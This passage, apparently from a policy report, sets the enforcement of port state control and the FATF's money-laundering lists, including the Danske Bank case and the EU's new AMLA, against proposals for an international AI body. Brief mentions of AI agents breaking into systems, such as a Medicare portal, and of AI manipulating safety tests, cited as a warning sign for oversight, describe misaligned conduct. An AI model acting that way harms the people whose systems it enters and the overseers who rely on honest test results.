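These figures leave out the time before the inspector came aboard. Nobody outside the company knows how long the fire pump on the *Themis* had been substandard, and a low-risk ship can go three years without an inspection. A defect could therefore still take years to correct. Port state control removes almost all the delay after detection but does less to shorten the delay before it.

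Detention also costs the owner money. Suppose, with invented figures, that an owner can save $40,000 by putting off a repair, the ship earns $20,000 a day, and an inspector has a 50% chance of finding the fault. If inspectors detain every ship found with the fault and the repair takes five days, the owner expects to lose 0.5 × $100,000 = $50,000, which is more than the saving. If the inspector had to go through a reluctant government, with the 0.13 chance of success from the earlier example, the expected loss would fall to $6,500.

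### Ships that keep failing

Some owners treat detention as an ordinary expense, so the Paris MoU can also ban a ship from every port in its region. According to Paris MoU's *Banning*, a ship is banned after three detentions in 36 months if its flag is on the black list, or three in 24 months if its flag is on the intermediate grey list. This rule does not cover ships with white-list flags, but a ship of any flag can be banned for leaving port while under detention or for failing to reach an agreed repair yard.

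| Ban for repeated detentions | When it can end |
|---|---|
| First | After 3 months |
| Second | After 12 months |
| Third | After 24 months, if the ship has a white-list flag and its company has a good record; otherwise never |
| Detention after a third ban | Never |

The cargo ship *Olga S* has been banned twice from Paris MoU ports. In the autumn of 2024, when it flew the flag of St Kitts and Nevis, Italian inspectors detained it at Chioggia, its third detention in 24 months, according to Inspenet's *MV "OLGA S" loses access to Paris MoU ports after third detention*. The resulting ban lasted until 21 August 2025, much longer than the three-month minimum, according to Paris MoU's *Ban of M/V "OLGA S"* (2025). By then the ship had moved to Tanzania's flag, but changing flags does not end a ban. On 9 January 2026, 141 days after the ban ended, Dutch inspectors detained the ship in Rotterdam,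 and it then received a 12-month ban, according to Paris MoU's *M/V "OLGA S"* (2026).

The ban kept the ship out of European ports for most of a year, but it did not make the owner careful. It may also have moved the danger elsewhere, since a banned ship can keep trading in other regions.

Another weak point is that if a port cannot do the repairs, the authorities may let the ship sail to the nearest suitable yard if they think it can get there safely. Romania detained the *Lily Ha*, a Togolese-flagged ship, at Constanta on 16 December 2025. Paris MoU's *M/V "LILY HA"* (2026) reports that the ship left on 27 January and never called at the agreed yard in Turkey. It was banned 20 days after it left. The *Amir 1*, under Tanzania's flag, left the same port on 27 April and also missed its yard in Turkey. Paris MoU's *M/V "AMIR 1"* (2026) announced its ban 17 days later. In both cases the port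 released the ship before anyone had checked the repairs.

Australia bans ships more readily. In March 2026 the Australian Maritime Safety Authority received a complaint that the crew of the *Ocean Bright*, a bulk carrier registered in Liberia, had gone two months without pay. Inspectors met the ship at Newcastle and found that eight sailors were owed US$46,334, according to Baird Maritime's *Foreign-flagged bulk carrier banned from Australian ports due to wage nonpayments*. They also found 18 faults, four of them serious enough for detention, Marine Link reported. The authority made the owner fix the faults and then barred the ship until 4 September. Because of the complaint, the inspectors did not have to wait for the ship's next scheduled visit.

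### What inspections achieve

Paris MoU members carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025. They found faults in 60 percent of inspections, detained ships 688 times (4.18 percent of inspections) and issued 19 bans. The detention rate was up from 2.99 percent in 2019, and the Paris MoU found no particular kind of fault behind the rise. Ships may be in worse condition, or inspectors may have become better at choosing which ones to board.

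Other regions have quite different results. Members of the Asia-Pacific agreement made a record 35,546 inspections in 2025 and their detention rate fell, according to the Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*. The Black Sea rate rose to 9.07 percent, according to IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*. Some of the difference comes from the ships, but inspectors differ too. Graziano, Cariou and colleagues (2017), in *Port state control inspections in the European Union*, studied 32,206 inspections from 2014 and 2015 and found that member states differed significantly in how often their inspectors found faults and detained ships. This gives the owner of a ship in poor condition some reason to prefer certain ports.

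The best-known estimate of the effect on ships comes from *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* (Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, 2008), which used 4,080 observations from the Swedish Maritime Administration for 1996 to 2001. The paper used statistical models for count data and accounted for features such as a ship's age, type and flag. It estimated from 874 repeat inspections that inspectors reported 63 percent fewer faults at the next visit.

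That is a large effect, but the inspections probably did not cause all of it. Every ship in the comparison had already been inspected, so there were no uninspected ships to compare them with. A ship in unusually bad condition at one visit would tend to look better at the next anyway. The second count also leaves out ships that owners scrapped or moved to other regions to avoid inspectors.

The Indian Ocean figures are also a reason for caution. Mejia and colleagues examined 42,071 inspections there from 2002 to 2009. The average number of faults per inspection rose from 2.3 in 2002 to 3.4 in 2008, and the detention rate rose from 5.6 to 10 percent. If each inspection produced a lasting improvement of 63 percent, the average would probably fall, unless inspectors were looking harder or worse ships kept arriving. Both are plausible, so the figures do not refute the Swedish result, but they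 show that repairing individual ships does not necessarily improve the condition of the fleet as a whole.

Fewer faults matter mainly if they lead to fewer accidents, which is harder to establish. Mejia and colleagues point out that accident data are poor, that accidents are hard to link to earlier inspection records, and that nobody can observe an accident that an inspection prevented. Researchers who combined accident and inspection records could measure an effect on very serious accidents but not on lesser ones. *Exploring Key Factors for Long-Term Vessel Incident Risk Prediction* (2024) found that a ship's recent faults help predict its later incidents. This suggests that inspectors check things relevant to safety, but not that their visits prevent accidents.

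Ports could also use their inspectors better. Heij, Bijwaard and Knapp (2011) analysed more than 400,000 ship arrivals and found that ports could improve safety considerably by giving more weight to a ship's accident risk when choosing which to inspect. Knapp and Franses (2008) found that authorities in different regional agreements put too little trust in each other's inspections. A ship might be inspected several times in a short period, with little gained from the later inspections. They recommended coordinating the databases, reviewing how ports release detained ships and following up repairs across regions. The cases of the *Lily Ha* and the *Amir 1* suggest that the release of detained ships and the follow-up of repairs were still problems 18 years later.

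### Ships that stay out of reach

Port state control works only on ships that visit a port where someone will inspect them. The Paris MoU warns that substandard ships increasingly pass along its members' coasts without stopping. A coastal state generally has to let foreign ships pass peacefully through its waters, and inspectors cannot board a passing ship just because its papers look doubtful.

Some of these ships sail under false flags. Their operators claim registration in a country that never registered them, or use certificates from a fake registry. Many are old tankers carrying oil from countries under sanctions. No flag state is responsible for such a ship, so foreign governments have nobody to complain to. In May 2026 the Paris MoU said that the number of ships with fraudulent registrations was growing and that it was writing guidance for inspectors, which will help only when the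 ships come into port.

A ship flying a false flag can be treated as having no nationality, and under the law of the sea a warship may board such a ship on the high seas. But lawyers disagree about what the warship's government may do next. Acting at sea is also much harder than inspecting a ship in port, because a navy has to find the ship and be willing to risk a confrontation with whoever protects it.

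### What would count as a port for an AI model

An AI model is a set of files that can run in a distant data centre while customers use it over the internet. When OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal, nothing arrived in Australia that an official could have detained.

A government can instead block a firm's access to customers in its country. After Italy's order of 2023, OpenAI changed ChatGPT to win back its Italian customers, much as an owner repairs a ship to get out of port. DeepSeek, which denied operating in Italy, was more like a ship that passes without stopping. Even a successful block does less than a detention, because a detained ship cannot spill oil on anyone's coast, while a model blocked in Italy can still run elsewhere, and a criminal abroad can use it against Italians.

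The closest physical equivalent of a port is the data centre, so some proposals treat cloud and chip suppliers as a control point. A country could require any model that serves its hospitals or banks to run on servers in its territory. Officials could then test the local copy and shut the servers down if it failed. A large market might be able to impose this rule, but developers might stop serving a small one. Each additional site would also give thieves another place to steal the model's weights.

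Inspectors would also need to know which model they were inspecting. Every large merchant ship has an IMO number that stays with the hull through changes of name, owner and flag, so the *Olga S* could not escape its record by moving to Tanzania's register. Models have no such number, and anyone can retrain a downloaded model and offer it under a new name. A developer can also replace the model behind a website overnight. Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the weights they tested and have firms prove that their servers were running the same ones. Even a tiny alteration would change the fingerprint, so inspectors would have to decide which updates were minor enough to go ahead without a new test.

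## Money laundering: the FATF's lists and the Danske Bank failure

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets the world's standards against money laundering. It judges whether governments supervise their banks properly, much as ICAO does with airlines, but does not inspect banks itself. The FATF has no treaty behind it, yet governments rewrite their laws to stay off its lists, so some proposals for an international AI body copy its methods.

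Money laundering means making criminal profits look like legitimate income, usually by moving them through banks and companies in several countries. The G7 created the FATF in 1989 with the European Commission and eight other countries, according to *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), an Inter-American Development Bank working paper. The founders were mainly worried about drug money, and members later extended the FATF's work to the financing of terrorism. Its standards are 40 recommendations, which tell governments, for example, to make laundering a crime, require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments, and find out who really owns each company. More than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow them, most through regional bodies that run the same kind of evaluation as the FATF.

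### From an evaluation to a list

About once a decade, officials from other countries evaluate each government. They compare its laws with the 40 recommendations, then visit to see how well the system works in practice, for example whether the police investigate laundering and whether supervisors punish careless banks. The evaluators talk to banks, but only to learn how the government supervises them.

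FATF (2025) sets out what follows a bad result:

1. The government gets a one-year observation period to fix the problems, with help from other members.
2. If it makes too little progress, a regional group of officials drafts an action plan in consultation with the government.
3. The government makes a high-level political commitment to finish the plan on time, and the FATF adds the country to its grey list.
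4. The government reports regularly on its progress, and the FATF updates its lists three times a year.
5. When the government has finished the plan, evaluators visit to check the results, and the members vote the country off the list.

The FATF may blacklist a country whose government won't cooperate. It asks all countries to check dealings with blacklisted countries more closely and, in the worst cases, to restrict those dealings. In 2024 it asked for restrictions on Iran and North Korea and closer checks on Myanmar, according to *International cooperation*, a page from Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA.

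The grey list has force because banks fear their own regulators, though the list itself does not restrict any transaction. In 2012 the British bank HSBC agreed to pay American authorities about $1.9 billion after Mexican drug cartels had laundered money through it. Banks have since had a strong reason to avoid customers who might cause similar trouble.

A bank in a small country can rarely pay a supplier in dollars by itself. It needs an account at a larger "correspondent" bank with access to the American payment system. Suppose, with invented figures, that the correspondent earns $300,000 a year from this account and estimates a one in 5,000 chance each year that the account will lead to a $1 billion penalty. The expected penalty is $200,000 a year, so the account is worth keeping. If the FATF then puts the country on its grey list and the correspondent has to spend $150,000 a year on extra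 checks, it loses $50,000 a year on the account and will probably close it, which cuts off the small bank's access to dollars even though that bank has done nothing wrong.

The United States and other governments with large financial markets therefore provide the enforcement, although they may never make a decision about the listed country. This avoids some of the delay of referring a case to governments, but it also means that nobody controls how severe the penalty is.

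### South Africa, from evaluation to removal

South Africa's case shows how long the process takes when a government cooperates. A team led by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) visited in late 2019. Its report gave the country one of the two lowest grades on 20 of the 40 recommendations and found its system at most moderately effective on each of the eleven practical measures.

| Date | Event | Days since the report |
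|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2021 | The FATF publishes the evaluation | 0 |
| October 2022 | The observation period ends | about 365 |
| December 2022 | South Africa enacts two laws to close the main legal gaps | about 440 |
| 24 February 2023 | The FATF puts South Africa on the grey list | 505 |
| June 2025 | The FATF accepts that the government has finished its action plan | about 1,350 |
| 24 October 2025 | The FATF removes South Africa from the list | 1,478 |

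South Africa's parliament moved quickly once the deadline was close, and one of the new laws amended five existing acts. The FATF listed the country anyway, because it also wanted to see officials use the laws. South Africa's action plan had 22 tasks, including more investigations of complex laundering and quicker access to information about who owns companies. The FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2025) lists similar demands for Angola. The legal changes took South Africa about 14 months, and showing that they worked took almost three more years.

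Politicsweb's *South Africa greylisted* reported that Cambodia and Morocco left the list on the day South Africa joined it. Cambodia had been on the list for four years and Morocco for two. A procedure this slow suits the reform of a police force or a regulator, but a listing would not stop a particular bank that was laundering money at the time.

### What a listing costs

Whether a listing drives money away is hard to measure, because a country with weak regulation may put investors off even before the FATF lists it. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper, tried to separate the two effects. They used quarterly figures from 2000 to 2017 on 89 countries, most of them emerging or developing economies, and had 2,842 possible control variables, from exchange rates to American interest rates. Ordinary regression cannot handle that many.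 They used a method called lasso, which chooses the weight on each variable so as to minimise

average squared prediction error + λ × (sum of the absolute sizes of the weights).

The second term penalizes the use of variables, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A variable that adds little to the prediction gets a weight of zero and drops out. Kida and Paetzold ran lasso once to find the variables that predict capital flows and again to find those that predict a listing. They then put both sets into an ordinary regression along with the listing itself.

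They estimated that a listing cuts capital inflows by 7.6 percent of quarterly GDP (95 percent confidence interval: 4.6 to 10.5 percent). Foreign direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans each fell by about 3 percent of quarterly GDP or slightly more. South Africa's economy produces about $400 billion a year, or $100 billion a quarter, so a 7.6 percent loss would be $7.6 billion in a quarter.

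This estimate is probably too high. Only 0.7 percent of the observations involved a listing, and the estimate ranged from 4.8 percent of GDP with one quarter counted on either side of the listing to 8.2 percent with four. In a simpler comparison, money leaving the listed countries also fell by about 3 percent of GDP, which offset part of the loss, and inflows recovered after the initial drop. The statistical controls may also have missed bad news that reached investors at about the same time as the listing.

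Lagarda and Verastegui found a smaller effect. They used a related machine-learning method and compared flows just before and after the FATF published its decisions, when other conditions had little time to change. Inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP, or $1.3 billion to $2.6 billion for an economy of South Africa's size. After a country left the list, it recovered only 40 to 70 percent of the loss. Lagarda and Verastegui suggest that banks find it costly to rebuild correspondent relationships they have ended.

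Neither estimate measures what happened in South Africa. Record power cuts were hurting its economy when the FATF listed it in early 2023, so it is hard to separate their effect on investment from that of the listing.

#### Does the fear matter more than the loss?

The political scientist Julia Morse has made the best-known case that banks enforce the FATF's rules. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), Morse found that international banks moved money away from listed states and that the listings significantly increased the number of states with laws against terrorist financing. According to Kida and Paetzold, Morse estimated that bank inflows fell by about 15 to 16 percent, using data for 2010 to 2015.

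Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, questioned whether markets punish listed countries. Morse's estimate covers only ten listed countries, because the others lacked some of the economic data. Dropping those economic controls barely changes the result for the ten and allows all 47 listed countries to be included. With all 47, the estimated fall shrinks to between 2 and 3 percent, which is too small to distinguish from zero. One likely reason is that banks already use dozens of other lists and buy risk reports on individual customers, so they learn little from the grey list.

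Payment records offer some support for Morse. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramaki found that a country received 7 to 10 percent fewer payments from the rest of the world after it was listed, according to Kida and Paetzold. The number of payments it sent did not change consistently.

Governments may reform because they expect heavy losses from being listed, even if the actual losses would be small. But this threat could weaken if a few listed countries publicly ignored the FATF and suffered little, because other governments would notice.

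By October 2024 the FATF had reviewed 137 countries and territories and publicly identified 112 of them as having weak systems. Of these, 85 had made the required reforms and left the process, according to FATF figures in SAMIFIN's *"Black and grey" lists*, a page from Madagascar's financial intelligence unit. That is 76 percent, a good record for a body that cannot fine anyone. It is harder to establish how many of these reforms the FATF's pressure caused, because some of the 85 would have reformed anyway. The FATF also decides for itself when a country has done enough.

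### Objections to the lists

Some critics say that governments learn to satisfy the evaluators without catching more criminals. Lagarda and Verastegui cite a 2025 study by Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) report estimates that authorities intercept 0.1 to 1.1 percent of criminal money, but add that these figures leave out the crimes that the rules deter. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested banks by approaching them as fictitious customers whose stories should have raised suspicion. Many banks offered to serve them anyway, and banks in the leading financial powers were among the worst.

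In response, the FATF's latest round of evaluations, which began in late 2025 and will take almost six years, puts more emphasis on whether a country's system works in practice. South Africa's extra three years show that the FATF holds countries to this. But counting investigations and prosecutions is a flawed way to measure results, because a police force can raise the numbers by opening easy cases.

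The lists also hurt poorer states most. Lagarda and Verastegui found that inflows fell mainly in emerging and developing economies, and they cite work by De Koker and colleagues linking listings to cuts in development aid. The FATF tells banks not to disrupt aid, charity work or the money that migrants send home, but banks need not consider who else uses an account before closing it.

In October 2024 the FATF changed its criteria to focus its reviews on its own members, high-income countries and countries whose financial sectors hold more than $10 billion. It reviews the least developed countries only if it agrees that they pose a significant risk, and it can give them two years of observation instead of one. This is fairer, since little of the world's laundered money passes through a poor country with a tiny banking sector. But some of the countries with the weakest anti-laundering systems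 will face less pressure to improve them.

The charge of political bias goes back to the first blacklist, in 2000. The FATF named 15 countries and territories that year and eight more the next, none of them members. The World Bank and the IMF objected to this one-sided process, and in 2002 the FATF suspended it to win their help with evaluations. Members now face the same procedure as everyone else, and two of them, Turkey and South Africa, have since been on the grey list.

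Governments decide which countries go on the lists, and they have their own interests. India's foreign minister said in 2021 that his government had kept Pakistan on the grey list. He may have been exaggerating for his party, and Pakistan did have serious gaps, but such remarks make the process look less technical than the FATF intends. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 but did not list Russia that year, although Ukraine asked the FATF to do so. Members decide by consensus, so a few friendly governments can keep a country off the lists.

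### Danske Bank in Estonia

Neither Denmark nor Estonia has ever been on the FATF's lists. Denmark came first or joint first in Transparency International's ranking of the least corrupt countries every year from 2012 to 2016. During those years, Denmark's largest bank, Danske Bank, was running one of the biggest laundering operations ever discovered.

Danske Bank acquired its Estonian business in 2007, when it bought Finland's Sampo Bank. The Estonian branch held accounts for thousands of foreign customers, many of them from Russia and other former Soviet states. Gronholt-Pedersen (2019) of Reuters reports that in 2018 Danske admitted that about €200 billion in suspicious transactions had passed through the branch between 2007 and 2015, but that figure is the total these customers moved, and the bank said only that it expected a large part to be suspicious. The total averages about €22 billion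 a year, roughly equal to Estonia's annual economic output.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2007 | Russia's central bank warns the Danish supervisor about suspicious payments |
| 2012–2013 | The Estonian supervisor raises concerns with the Danish supervisor |
| December 2013 | A manager in the Baltic business, Howard Wilkinson, alerts head office |
| 2014 | The Estonian supervisor inspects the branch twice |
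| 2015 | The Estonian supervisor forces the bank to close its high-risk foreign accounts |
| September 2018 | Danske publishes the €200 billion figure, and its chief executive resigns |
| April 2019 | European supervisors vote against finding a breach of EU law |
| December 2022 | Danske pleads guilty in the United States |

About eight years passed between the first warning and the closure of the accounts, even though the authorities had detected the problem at the start. The delay came from the way EU law divided supervision. The Danish supervisor was responsible for the bank as a whole, including its management and capital. The Estonian supervisor was responsible for checking the branch's anti-money-laundering controls, but could not give orders to the head office in Copenhagen. When the Estonian supervisor shared its concerns, the Danish supervisor asked the bank about them and accepted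 its assurances. Each supervisor could believe that the other was dealing with the matter, and they later blamed each other in public.

The Estonian supervisor eventually forced the closure after investigating laundering through the foreign customers' accounts, according to Willkie's *European Banking authority says Estonian and Danish regulators did not violate EU* (2019), a law firm's note. It had that power much earlier.

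The FATF's method could hardly have caught the laundering at Danske's Estonian branch. Its evaluators come about once a decade and judge a national system as a whole, and the branch held only about half a percent of the group's assets. Jurisdictional certification covers a state's supervision but not its individual firms, so it will always be liable to miss one branch laundering billions in a country with sound laws, honest officials and good average results. The FATF's 2017 evaluation criticised Denmark's banking supervision, but by then the accounts had been closed for two years.

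#### The penalty came from New York

The heaviest penalty came from the United States, a market state. Many of the payments were in dollars and passed through American banks, so American prosecutors could bring a case. On 13 December 2022 Danske pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit bank fraud. It had misled American banks about the branch's customers and controls so that they would keep handling the payments. It agreed to pay about $2 billion in total to the American and Danish authorities.

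The bank had earned about 1.5 billion Danish kroner (roughly $235 million) from the foreign customers. By the deterrence formula, a $2 billion penalty makes that business unprofitable if the chance of detection and punishment is above 235 ÷ 2,000, or about 12 percent. Danske's managers had seen eight years of warnings lead to nothing, so they may well have thought the chance was lower.

The penalty also came about seven years after the accounts closed. It punished the bank's shareholders, many of whom bought their shares after the laundering stopped, and recovered almost none of the criminals' money.

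### The vote that cleared the supervisors

On 21 September 2018 the European Commission asked the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that coordinates banking supervision, to investigate whether the two supervisors had broken EU law. The EBA appointed a panel of its chair and six members of its board. The panel proposed a formal recommendation finding several breaches between 2007 and 2014, according to the EBA's letter to the Commission, *Request to investigate a possible breach of Union law* (2019). The board rejected the proposal on 16 April 2019, 207 days after the request.

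The panel's confidential report leaked to newspapers a few days later. It listed four breaches, including the two supervisors' failure to cooperate, according to Agence Europe's *Inaction of European Banking Authority in Danske Bank case under fire*. The board members who outvoted the panel were the heads of the national supervisors. Sven Giegold, a German member of the European Parliament, complained that the Danish and Estonian supervisors had been "allowed to vote on their own discharge".

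The board had legal reasons for its decision. Some members accepted, with hindsight, that supervision had failed, but did not think the failures broke EU law. Many also thought the directives' duties to supervise and cooperate were too vague to support a finding of a breach. (A directive sets goals that each member state turns into its own law.) The Danish FSA (2019), the country's financial supervisor, welcomed the decision and said it had followed EU law throughout.

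These arguments may be right about the law, but a system in which two supervisors can miss €200 billion without breaking any rule needs different rules. The vote also had the weakness of every peer review, because each supervisor on the board knew it might be investigated next. National governments are in the same position when they judge each other's regulators in the FATF, although there the accused country can clear itself only by blocking a consensus. In any case, a recommendation would have come four years too late to change supervision of the branch.

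### The EU's new authority

In response, the EU created the Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) in 2024, a Frankfurt agency that the Commission had proposed in 2021. The old rules failed partly because 27 states had turned the directives into 27 different sets of law, according to International Banker's *One Rulebook, One Supervisor* (2026). From 10 July 2027, a single regulation will apply directly to firms in every member state. AMLA will supervise some firms itself and be able to take over the supervision of others when a national supervisor fails.

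From 2028 the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) will directly supervise 40 of the riskiest financial groups, with powers to inspect them, give them orders and fine them. A firm is eligible if it operates in at least six EU countries on a sufficient scale. Boffa's *How Europe's 40 directly supervised will be decided* gives the threshold as 20,000 customers or €50 million in transactions. A chair and five full-time board members, who do not represent national supervisors, will decide on individual firms, so the Danish and Estonian supervisors would have no vote in a case like Danske Bank's.

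National supervisors remain responsible for firms that AMLA, the EU's anti-money-laundering authority, does not supervise directly, whereas the EU's AI Office supervises every general-purpose model itself. The European Union's *Article 32 Requests to act in exceptional circumstances* (2024) sets out a procedure that AMLA can use if it has signs of serious, repeated or systematic breaches by a nationally supervised firm, with a deadline for almost every step.

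| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| AMLA asks the national supervisor to investigate, consider penalties or order the firm to stop | AMLA chooses when |
| The supervisor tells AMLA what it has done or will do | 10 working days |
| If the supervisor does not comply or reply, AMLA asks the Commission for permission to take over | No fixed period |
| The Commission decides | One month |
| AMLA becomes the firm's supervisor | The tenth working day after AMLA hears of the decision |

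If AMLA acts at once at each step, it can take over a firm's supervision in about two months. At Danske's average rate, the Estonian branch would have moved about €3.7 billion in that time, a small part of its total. AMLA can supervise the firm for up to three years and can ask for one extension of up to three more, after which supervision returns to the national supervisor. This is the first procedure in any of these fields to specify exactly what happens, and when, if the responsible state does nothing about a firm.

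AMLA's first request may ask a national supervisor only to "investigate" and to "consider" penalties, so a reluctant supervisor could arguably comply by replying in time, opening a slow investigation and deciding against a penalty. AMLA can close this gap by asking for a specific order instead, including an order to stop a practice. AMLA also has to know about the problem. National supervisors must report firms whose situation is getting rapidly worse, but they can't report problems they fail to notice. AMLA can also act on its own information or on a credible tip from anyone, so a warning like the one from Russia's central bank could start the process.

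Two other powers fit the Danske case even better. A supervisor can ask AMLA to take over supervision of a firm, under the European Union's *Article 14 Additional transfer of direct supervision tasks and powers* (2024). That would help a small authority facing a bank much bigger than itself. AMLA can also help to settle disputes between supervisors, including those over another supervisor's failure to act, under the European Union's *Article 33 Settlement of disagreements between financial supervisors in cross-border situations* (2024). The Estonian supervisor could have used this power in 2013, had it existed, when the Danish supervisor accepted the bank's assurances.

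#### How far AMLA has got

AMLA began work in summer 2025 and took over the EBA's duties on money laundering in January 2026, according to Freshfields' *Unveiling AMLA's Blueprint* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *Europe's anti-money laundering body set to be fully operational in 2028* (2026) reported that AMLA had hired 120 of its planned 432 staff by early February.

AMLA has begun choosing firms. In May it told national supervisors to send it data on possible candidates by 15 August, and it planned to finish a provisional list of eligible firms by the end of September (AMLA, 2026). The final list is due in the fourth quarter of 2027 (Boffa, *The 7 factors that will define which banks, fintechs, cryptos are selected*, 2026). On 1 October AMLA finished three sets of technical standards on how firms must check their customers and sent them to the Commission for adoption (National Law Review, *EU Anti-Money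 Laundering Authority Finalises Three Technical Standards on AML/CFT Requirements*, 2026). In early December it was still building its data platform and settling its supervisory procedures (Cyprus Mail, *EU anti-money laundering authority explores wider use of AI to strengthen supervision*, 2026).

AMLA has therefore not yet supervised any bank directly, and more than nine years will have passed between Danske's admission and the start of direct supervision. Much of that time went on negotiating the law and setting up the agency. It will also be some time before anyone knows whether AMLA can detect a case like Danske's. Danske operated in enough countries to have been eligible for direct supervision, but AMLA will choose its 40 firms by the risk of the whole group. A branch with half a percent of a group's assets would be easy to overlook, so the data AMLA is now collecting will have to cover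 each branch's customers and how much money they move.

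## Proposals for an international AI body

AMLA will be able to take over supervision of a bank because the EU's 27 members agreed in advance to let it. No government has proposed an equally strong power for AI. Most designs for an international AI body leave it to the developer's home government to issue orders. They differ mainly in how the body would learn of a violation and in what other countries would do if that government did not act.

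The idea of an international AI body took off in spring 2023, when OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, supported them. Less than a year later, interest in a single global body had faded, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which expected several overlapping institutions to emerge instead. The Institute for Law & AI's literature review, *International AI Institutions*, counts 49 proposals based on seven kinds of institution. The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 brought the idea of a global body back into politics.

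### Certifying governments

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would do for AI roughly what ICAO does for aviation. It would set minimum standards and certify the governments that meet them. To be certified, a country would have to put the standards into law, have a regulator able to enforce them, and probably show results, as the FATF's evaluators require.

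The standards could include three kinds of licence: for any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, for the firms that train such models, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips. A data centre could not rent computing power to an unlicensed firm. These numbers fit together. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in training it might manage 40 percent of that. The time a training run takes is

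operations ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip).

A thousand chips would need 10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days, to reach the licensing threshold. A data centre half that size could do the same run in two months without a licence, and a developer could split a run between several small data centres. Trager and colleagues suggest that data centres report large training runs, partly so that regulators can spot this.

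Trade restrictions would enforce certification. Certified countries would refuse AI products whose supply chains run through an uncertified country, and would refuse to sell that country chips and other inputs. Such enforcement usually fails because each government wants the others to bear the cost. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest that any country breaking these restrictions should lose its own certificate. Governments could then avoid enforcing the rules only by coordinating with one another.

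Suppose, with invented figures, that the organisation has ten members and that refusing a listed country's AI costs each of them $4 billion a year. A member that kept buying it would lose its certificate, and with it $9 billion a year of AI trade with the other nine members, so every member does better to comply. But if one large market that accounts for $6 billion of that trade leaves the organisation, each remaining member would lose only $3 billion by breaking the rule, and so would do better to break it. Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of a few key markets could set off a cascade of this kind.

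The IAIO would inspect a company only if the company's government invited it, which would mainly suit small countries that cannot afford their own experts. A country with large developers would have its own regulator and little reason to invite the IAIO. The company's government would still impose any penalty. Trager and colleagues write that the IAIO's monitoring would then have to be "credibly connected to state enforcement mechanisms" so that governments deal with failures in a timely way, but they do not specify how quickly.

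#### Reports from cloud companies

Trager returned to the idea in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December 2026, proposing an AI stability organisation that would not need a treaty. Leaders could create it by a summit declaration, as the G7 created the FATF, and Trager thinks this could happen within months. It would not send inspectors into companies. Its standards might ban models that pose serious biological risks, require outside safety tests, and allow AI to develop its own successors only under strict supervision and with a way to stop it.

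Trager argues that checking whether a country has adopted the standards would be easy because laws are public. Inspectors would not need to visit California, for example, to find out whether the United States requires companies to report AI incidents. This is true of the text of the law, but showing that officials use it takes much longer, as it did for South Africa under the FATF.

The new version would also gather information about companies through cloud providers, which rent out servers and chips. Providers would analyse activity on their systems and report violations, as banks report suspicious payments. *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, a summary of the article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, explains that providers need not fear losing customers to less strict rivals if every member imposes the same duty. Members could later add a global register of computing power.

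A cloud provider can easily see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, so it could catch an unlicensed training run. It would have more trouble noticing an hour of requests to a public website, as in the Medicare breach. Some of the largest developers, including Google, also own the data centres they train in, so a duty on cloud providers would in effect ask these companies to report themselves.

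According to Trager, countries could use the chip supply chain as leverage. The Netherlands could withhold the lithography machines that print advanced chips, Germany the optical equipment, South Korea the memory, and Japan and Taiwan the materials for making chips. Countries that met the standards would get access to advanced models, computing power and trade deals.

#### Two variations

Haydn Belfield, a British AI policy researcher, proposed an "IAEA for AI" in 2025. His International AI Agency would monitor and harmonise national regulation, as the IAIO would, but inspectors would matter less than the comparison with the IAEA suggests. Its only means of enforcement would be a companion agreement barring states without a certified regulator from importing advanced chips. Customs officers can stop a chip far more easily than they can work out whether software contains foreign AI. But a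 state that lost its certificate could keep using the chips it already had. The threat would also mean little to China, which American export controls already cut off from the best chips.

Wagman (2026), who chaired the FATF's risk group and ran Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* that independent panels of public- and private-sector experts assess companies as well as governments. Companies and states that met the criteria would gain trust and market access, and the rest would face rising costs, ideally across the whole G20. Assessing companies directly would help to catch a case like Danske Bank's. But experts from industry would be judging their competitors or their own future employers, and European supervisors' vote to clear two of their colleagues is a warning about such conflicts of interest.

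In September, Wagman (2026) proposed in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that governments agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate safety tests, or an unusual jump in a developer's use of chips. Signs that danger was approaching faster than the safeguards could keep up would trigger a requirement for developers to slow or pause specified work. This resembles the "snapback" of sanctions on Iran, which governments also agreed in advance. The hard part is deciding who judges whether the signs have appeared. An expert panel might do it in days, while governments would probably argue for years, as they did over Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz.

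### The leaders' Call and Canada's board

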